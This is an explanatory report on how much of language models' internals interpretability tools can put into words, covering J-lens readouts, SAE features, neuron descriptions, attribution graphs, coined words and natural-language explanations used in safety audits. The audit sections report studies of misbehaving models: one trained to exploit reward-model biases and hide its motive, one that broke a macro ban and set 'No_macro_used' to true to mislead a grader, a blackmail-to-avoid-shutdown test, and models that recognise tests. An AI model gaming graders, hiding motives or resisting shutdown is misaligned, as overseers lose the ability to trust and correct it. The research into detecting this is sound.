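To measure how many J-lens vectors are active at once, the researchers approximated each activation with a sum of J-lens vectors and gradually allowed more of them. They did the same with an equally large set of random directions. They stopped counting when an additional J-lens vector improved the approximation less than an additional random direction did. The count was close to zero in roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, it levelled off at a median of about 25, although it varied with context.

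They then measured how much variance this number of vectors explains. At the middle layers they tested, it was never more than 10% beyond what the random directions explained.

The comparison with random directions is necessary because a large enough set always contains some that fit by chance. If an activation has 4,096 entries that vary independently and equally, the best of 100,000 random directions would explain about 0.5% of the variance, and the best 25 together would explain roughly 8%. Without a control, a lens that detected nothing could appear to explain that much of an activation.

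Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers had Claude read lists of 80 words and checked after each comma which of the words were among the top 25 entries of the readout at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared within the first few items, before Claude had read most of it. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The model seems to represent the category through many related words at once, and it drops them within a few words when the list moves to another category.

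How many thoughts a model can hold at once also depends on what it is doing, so a count of active vectors can't be a fixed limit. When Claude had to think of citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, both often appeared at the same token. When it had to think of citrus fruits and silently evaluate 3² − 2, both rarely did. At tokens where one was present, the other appeared 9% of the time, compared with the 29% expected if they were unrelated.

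The researchers also checked how many SAE features lie in the J-space. They computed a J-lens score for each feature and each token in the vocabulary, then measured whether a few tokens stood far above the rest. Their measure was excess kurtosis, which for scores s with mean m and standard deviation σ is

κ = E[(s − m)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis (κ) is 0 for a bell curve and large when there are a few extreme values. A feature for numerical limits and ranges had a κ of 20.9, and its top tokens were "limit" and similar words in several languages. The researchers excluded features that mainly predict the next token, since these also have a high κ. The share of all the SAE's features that remained and passed the threshold rose in the middle layers and peaked at about 15%.

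Most of the features outside the J-space concern syntax and bookkeeping. One responds to the loop variable in code that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third to section headings in academic papers. Their top J-lens tokens are unrelated to these meanings. SAE features don't always correspond to the model's own units, so the 15% figure is approximate. The features inside the J-space don't make up 15% of the activity at a typical token, because they activate more strongly than average but, in many layers, less often.

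These figures show the limits of one lens, not of language in general. "The first digit of a page range in an academic citation" is a clear description, but the J-lens misses it because no single token expresses it. NLAs, which can write several paragraphs, reconstruct well over half of the variance, although their scores don't guarantee that the text is true. Some of the remaining 90% is therefore easy to put into words with a different tool, but the J-lens can't measure how much.

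### How accurate are descriptions of neurons?

In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of 307,200 GPT-2 neurons, which give an early figure for the share of components with a good description. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI stated that the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, which summarises the study, gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 neurons.

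The low scores for neurons can't be due to language alone. OpenAI's researchers also searched the same layer for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well, and the descriptions of these combinations scored 0.718 on average. The search selected combinations for being easy to describe, so the higher score doesn't mean that they cover more of what the layer does.

Even the few high-scoring descriptions did badly in a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of what they responded to matched the descriptions. For example, a neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 in one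 sentence but not to 2003 in another.

The original scores missed such errors because each used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five random ones. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. The score can reveal the mistake only if one of the random passages mentions 2001. If a share p of all passages does, the probability is

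1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at 0.1%, the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time, so a description that is wrong about half of the years it names could get a perfect score. Among the 300 neurons, higher original scores weren't associated with better accuracy in the new test, but all the original scores were high, which makes any relationship harder to see.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the effects their descriptions suggest. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they would give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2000 is", replace the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no effect. This is strong evidence that the neuron isn't where the model stores the year, but weaker evidence against the description of what the neuron responds to, because the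 model may spread the year over many neurons, in which case changing one would do little.

Some errors come from the vagueness of ordinary language. To test the description "years between 2000 and 2003", the researchers had to decide whether it includes 2000 and 2003. They counted both, but a reader could reasonably disagree and expect the neuron to behave differently.

These results are for GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons in an old model. Most later work uses newer models to describe SAE features, which tend to be easier to interpret.

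### Good descriptions of an untrained model

A high score for SAE features can also be misleading. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting models' activations, and had Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 features from each SAE. They scored each description by showing Llama passages with certain tokens marked and asking whether the marks matched the feature.

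Features from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small, and for the largest model they overlapped across layers. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

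A model with random weights can't predict text, but its activations still depend on which tokens it receives. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to one particular word, and "responds to this word" describes that feature accurately. Features in the random models did tend to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract properties.

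The descriptions of the random models' features may still be accurate. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs simple computation, such as preserving patterns in its input, and an SAE may describe this faithfully. But if a model that has learned nothing can get a high share of good descriptions, researchers can't use that share alone to measure how much of a trained model's learned computation the descriptions cover. They would also need to report the random model's score.

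### Replacing a layer with text

If every feature had a complete description, researchers could replace part of a model with text. A language model would use the descriptions and the input to predict which features should be active and how strongly, and the rest of the original model would run on those predictions. EleutherAI tried this with layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 131,000 features, roughly 50 of which are active at a given token. In preliminary experiments, the replacement almost completely destroyed the model's performance. The researchers then examined the prediction tasks separately to find out why.

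Llama-3.1-8B received a short text and a feature's description, and had to predict whether the feature was active at the last token. It identified 42% of the active features on average. The larger Llama-3.1-70B identified only 44%, and training the smaller model for the task reduced its figure to 28%. The smaller model did best, at 58%, when it was also given each description's score from earlier tests.

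Missing half of the active features would be tolerable if the model found the strongest ones. Gemma's predictions were roughly as close to its original predictions with only the strongest 20% of the active features as with the full SAE. Strongly active features were also easier to identify from their descriptions.

The inactive features cause a much bigger problem. The language model correctly rejected about 90% of them, but there are about 131,000, so it would wrongly select about 13,000. If it also found 21 of the 50 active features, only about one in 600 of the features it selected would be active. Even if it rejected 99.9% of the inactive features, it would wrongly select about 131, six times as many as it correctly found. EleutherAI estimates that the method would need to reject between 99.9% and 99.99% of them. Choosing only the most confident predictions didn't help, because they hardly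 ever included an active feature.

The descriptions were even less useful for predicting how strongly a feature is active. When the language model rated this from 0 to 9, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.21 with the true values, although the test included only active features. A label such as "legal clauses" doesn't indicate how strongly the feature should respond to a particular clause, so a more capable reader might not do much better with the same label.

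This is a demanding test, because descriptions can help a person understand a model even when they are far too imprecise to run it. The result also depends on the model that reads the descriptions. EleutherAI used fairly small models from 2024, and a current one might get more information from the same text. But the test does measure whether the descriptions are good enough when the model being explained needs all of them at once, which scores for individual descriptions can't show.

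### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

EleutherAI compared its results with the performance of the model with the SAE in place, so they don't include what the SAE itself fails to capture. Perfect labels for every feature would still leave this error. As Engels and colleagues found, a linear function of the activation can predict about half of it, which gives two parts:

x = SAE(x) + Bx + n

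Here x is the activation and SAE(x) is the SAE's reconstruction. Bx is the part of the error that a fixed matrix B can predict from the activation, leaving out a constant offset, and n is the nonlinear remainder.

We would expect a large linear part if an SAE has simply not learned some features. If the activation contains 100 features in nearly separate directions and the SAE has learned 80 of them, a matrix can recover the other 20 by picking out their directions. The nonlinear remainder doesn't fit this explanation, because no such matrix can recover it.

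The linear part of the error accounted for between 15% and 72% of its variance across SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2. The error was less predictable in SAEs that allow more features to be active at once. Its size was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length for most SAEs and layers. Large SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

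The researchers tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear remainder. They first kept the SAE's features but used a better search algorithm to choose which ones should be active. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the remainder. They then tried to predict the error from SAE features of the model components that feed into the layer. These explained up to about 10% of the total error and between 4% and 14% of the remainder, so features from earlier steps may account for some of what looks unexplained at one point in the model.

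The matrix B can predict error and show where information is missing, but it has no labels and doesn't show what that information means. The split between linear and nonlinear error also depends on the SAE, so a large nonlinear remainder doesn't prove that the model stores information in a form that words can't describe.

### How much of an output can researchers trace?

The methods so far describe an activation or a component. Attribution graphs aim to explain how a model gets from a prompt to one output, and the trace of 36 + 59 used this method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the graphs work, mainly with a small 18-layer model.

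The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the feed-forward networks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward networks at that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for all the feed-forward networks produces a replacement model made of more interpretable parts.

The best replacement model, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But even when the two models choose the same token, they may reach it in different ways.

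To explain a single prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as separate terms and keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, as they were in the original model. The output then matches exactly. This exact match is no evidence of full understanding, because the added terms make up for whatever the features miss. What the graph gains is that each feature's input becomes a simple sum:

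h_t = Σ a_s w_{s→t}

a_s is how active an earlier feature s is, and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to feature t. Some terms come from the errors. The graph doesn't show what caused the errors, so any path that reaches one ends there.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the parts that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The result still often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which a person has to group and label to make the graph readable. The 20% is only the loss from this removal, so it doesn't mean that the remaining graph explains 80% of the model's computation.

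The graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they moved it from those positions. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying that word's first letter, and from there to "DAG". "National" has hardly any effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences which positions the attention heads attend to, an influence the method leaves out.

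The researchers checked their graphs by changing features inside the original model. The effects on other features and the output were generally of the kind the graphs predicted, with some deviations. According to the notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the method gives satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts. That figure reflects the researchers' judgement of their own understanding, so others might arrive at a different one. Published examples probably come from the successful cases and may make the method look more complete than it is.

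### The figures side by side

The percentages in the following table can't be added up or averaged, because they measure different things in different models.

| Measure | Method | Model | Figure | What the figure does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | About 25 J-lens vectors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10% beyond random directions | How much longer text could describe, or how much this part affects the output |
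| Variance reconstructed | NLA explanations | Several Claude models | 60–80% | Whether the explanations are true |
| Variance of the SAE error that is linearly predictable | Fixed matrix, tested by Engels and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 15–72% | What the missing information means |
| Prediction quality kept | SAE with 16 million features | GPT-4 | Loss equivalent to 90% less training compute | Which abilities suffer most |
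| Prediction quality kept | Cross-layer transcoder in place of all feed-forward networks | 18-layer model | Same next token on 50% of selected prompts | Whether both models work in the same way |
| Components with an accurate description | Neuron descriptions with a score of at least 0.8 | GPT-2 | About 0.6% | Whether these descriptions pass stricter tests |
| Components with an accurate description | The best neuron descriptions, retested by Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 | Neurons respond to 64% of matching words; 50% of their responses match | How accurate descriptions of SAE features are |
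| Components with an accurate description | Active SAE features identified from text by EleutherAI | Gemma 2 9B, one layer | 42%, or 58% with extra information | How well a stronger reader would do |
| Components within reach of the method | SAE features in the J-space | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most about 15% | Whether the others have a description longer than one token |
| Behaviour traced causally | Attribution graph after removing 90% of its nodes | 18-layer model | About 20% less behaviour explained than by the full graph | Why attention heads look where they do, and what causes the error terms |

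## What can supplement words where they fall short?

A label such as "legal clauses" doesn't give a numerical value for any particular clause, which is one reason EleutherAI could not run part of a model on text descriptions. A formula or a program can supply these values. When no word exists for a concept, researchers can coin one or teach the concept through examples.

### Equations, plots and programs

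We can say in words that a model places numbers on circles. The formula for the number helix, h_a = C · B(a), also gives the exact position of 46 and its distance from 47, so researchers can test the formula on numbers they left out of the fit.

This precision is only useful if the formula has the right form. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the line and the four circles, and used regression only to fill in the matrix C. For Llama-3.1-8B, that matrix has 4,096 × 9 = 36,864 entries, too many to interpret one by one, so a person can understand only the form that the researchers proposed. This form may also fit one model much better than another, as the weak effect of sine waves in Gemma suggests.

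A plot can show how a model's activations are arranged without a formula. Anyone who sees the activations for the days of the week plotted as seven separate clusters can tell that the model has no smooth scale between the days. But a plot shows only two or three dimensions at a time, and the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku twists through six, so someone has to choose which dimensions to show.

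Programs are better suited to procedures. Claude's two paths for 36 + 59 can be written as a short program that computes a rough sum r and the exact last digit d, then returns the number ending in d that is closest to r. With r = 92 and d = 5, it returns 95. Researchers could run this program on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and count how often it agrees with the model, including on the model's mistakes. The program also predicts what kind of mistakes the model should make. If the rough sum were 89, for example, the program would return 85, which is off by exactly 10. Almost three-quarters of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by exactly 10, although GPT-J is a different model and may make these errors for another reason.

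A program can match a model's outputs without following the same procedure. One that adds by carrying the 1, for example, returns 95 just as the model does. To compare the procedures, researchers would have to change an intermediate value, such as the rough sum, in both the program and the model and check that the answers change in the same way. Language models can write such programs, but in the FIND benchmark their descriptions often missed local details. When a program is missing a detail, a test can at least catch the wrong outputs.

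### Phrases and new words

The template lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends the J-lens from single tokens to whole words, but it requires generating passages that lead up to each word. This is feasible for 12,700 words, but covering every two-word phrase they can form would require passages for more than 160 million ordered pairs. The oracle lens doesn't need a fixed list because a trained model generates the phrases, though that model could generate phrases that don't fit the activation.

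These vectors all stand for existing words or phrases. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the earlier proposal to coin new words for concepts that have none. They added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and set its initial vector to that of an unrelated word such as "accurate". They used the token in requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer." They paired each request with two responses, one that showed the intended concept and one that the model ordinarily gave. Training adjusted only the new token's vector to make the intended response more probable.

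The researchers did this for seven simple concepts, with 2,100 training examples each, and tested the new words on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training responses each word closed:

(score with the new word − normal score) / (score of the training responses − normal score)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training responses for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

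They then asked Gemma what the words meant, although its training on them had included no definitions. It said that answers of the kind meant by the word for wrong answers showed "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such definitions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. They tested single synonyms as well as longer descriptions, which another model, Gemini, wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The table shows the share of the gap that each closed:

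| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A high score shows that a description has the right effect, but the description can still be inaccurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, which is only one way of being wrong. For the word that meant frequent use of "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies. Even the modest score of 32% may therefore not reflect the content of Gemma's replies about the word.

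Some of the synonyms seem to describe the word that the vector started from. The vector for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The vector for "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these four closed more than 5% of the gap.

In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for "a record answer" didn't shorten its responses at all, so an odd noun alone doesn't seem to have this effect. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms. They are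 a problem for any verbal explanation, since a model could describe its state with a word that is correct by its own usage but misleads a human reader.

New words are most useful for concepts that are awkward to describe. The researchers trained one to mean "a response that Gemini would consider more probable than its usual one". Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. Examples worked better for short answers, which are easy to recognise from examples, with a success rate of 92% compared with 74% for a new word.

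This method starts from examples researchers have chosen, so it can't discover an unknown state by itself. Researchers would first have to find the state, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and collect texts in which it is active. A person would also have to learn the new word's meaning from such examples.

### Learning a concept without a definition

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn a machine's concept this way. The self-taught chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. When the search prefers one continuation to another, some concept may account for the preference. The researchers therefore looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

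v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t,

where z_t⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation and z_t⁻ the activation after t moves of a worse one. For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed. They favoured vectors with few nonzero entries to keep each concept simple, and used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

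The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to another program, which eliminated 97.6% of them. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on the others and compared its progress with that from training on random positions. They also required that a concept's vector be easier to rebuild from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

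Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. For each concept, they solved about four puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Three of the grandmasters improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 correct answers out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they went from 25% to 47% correct. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

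In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the position of Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. That weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

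Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it was small. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for more surprising moves. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped test this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the computer students. The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

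The results suggest that people can learn to apply a concept that nobody has defined for them, but they don't show that the concept can't be put into words. The grandmasters clearly explained many of AlphaZero's individual moves once they had seen them, and the researchers roughly described one concept as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board. They found it hard to describe exactly what all the examples of a concept had in common.

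Researchers could show people texts in which a language model's feature is active, then ask them to predict its activity in new texts. This would take a lot of expert time. It would also be hard to use in safety audits, which usually need findings that others can check, because a skill learned from examples is hard to put into a report.

### Verbal explanations in safety audits

Anthropic tested how much NLAs help in an audit by having an investigator look for the hidden motive behind a model's odd habits. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models. Developers had trained the target on documents about an invented study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, then taught it to act on 47 of them and hide its motive. To succeed, the investigator had to show that the target knew about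 these biases as a documented phenomenon. It did so 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs but no access to the target's training data, and less than 3% of the time without NLAs, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts with NLAs. The NLAs helped it connect the habits to their common cause, but it did not find significantly more habits. Training data could be a better source of evidence. When the investigator could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often looked for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs gave no benefit in that case.

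Because the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, it could mention reward-model bias based on information in its own weights rather than in the activation. This matters little for finding out what information the target stores, because the copy got its information from the target. It matters more if the investigator wants to claim that this information was active when the target added chocolate to a recipe.

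In an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a task prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead the grader. Anyone can see the false statement in the code, so only the claim about the motive depends on the explanations.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

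Auditors want to know whether a model recognises a test because it might behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 explanations. Opus showed signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. It also showed them in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned being tested in those transcripts. Anthropic's website gives a figure of less than 1% for real conversations.

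These percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation had an independent probability q of mentioning a test, the probability of at least one mention would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A q of 0.6% would be enough to produce 26%. The comparison with real conversations is therefore essential because it suggests that false alarms are rare in ordinary use. But benchmark problems look different from ordinary conversations, and some explanations name SWE-bench. The verbalizer may have inferred that the text was a benchmark problem from information about the text in the activation, even if the target had not made that inference.

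When the developers rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, the model's measured awareness of being tested stayed the same or fell. This is consistent with the NLA detecting the model's awareness, but also with the verbalizer recognising the test format, which rewriting removes. Adding a vector for "being tested" to the model's activations increased measured awareness in all six tests, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This shows that the NLA responds to the model's internal state, though the change was artificial. The developers recommend using the figures to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

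The J-lens offers a partly independent check. In other safety tests, its readouts contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing these representations can bring out malicious behaviour not seen before. This effect is better evidence than another matching explanation because it shows that the state affects the model's behaviour.

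### Repeated themes and single details

Anthropic's advice to read NLA explanations for their themes has a statistical basis, since repeated mentions of a theme can be stronger evidence than a single mention. Suppose an NLA mentions a theme at 40% of tokens where the activation contains it and at 5% of tokens where it does not. One mention then raises the odds that the theme is present by a factor of 8. Mentions at three tokens would raise the odds by a factor of 8³ = 512 if the errors were independent, but only by 8 if the NLA always repeated its mistakes. The real factor is probably between the two.

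A specific detail can be wrong in many more ways than a theme. Three explanations of an activation from a text about Korean history might name three different kings, all wrong, but give the same dynasty. This pattern suggests that the activation contains information about the dynasty and that the verbalizer made up the names.

Counting unrelated themes as well helps to check whether the verbalizer tends to mention them everywhere. The developers did this for the early version of Opus that answered some English prompts in other languages. In five transcripts, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. One of these prompts contained the word "vodka", but that word alone had not caused the switch, since the model still answered in Russian when the developers changed it to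 "champagne".

A theme that appears unprompted is stronger evidence than the answer to a direct question, because a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained decoders to answer questions about activations and found that rewording a question could shift the decoders' scores by 10% in either direction.

### When a readout shows nothing

In one of Anthropic's tests, where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA's explanations mentioned awareness of the test less often than Claude's own text did. Sampling is part of the reason. If signs of awareness appear at 1% of the tokens in a response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses all of them about 60% of the time. But the explanations for tokens next to Claude's written remarks about being tested didn't mention awareness either, so a larger sample might not have helped much.

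Reading an explanation of every token is rarely practical. Each explanation can run to 500 tokens, so a 10,000-token transcript could require 5 million tokens of text, and the developers consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. The choice of layer also matters. In the auditing game, NLA explanations for a later layer did not mention reward-model bias. J-lens readouts can also miss a state the model is using, such as the character count it needs for line breaks.

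A readout that shows no sign of a state is stronger evidence that the state is absent if auditors have shown that the tool can detect it under the same conditions. For example, they could artificially add the state to the activations and check whether the explanations mention it at the same layer and positions. Even then, the state could be present in a weaker or differently encoded form. A probe would take little enough compute to run on every token, but auditors could only use one for a state they already suspect.
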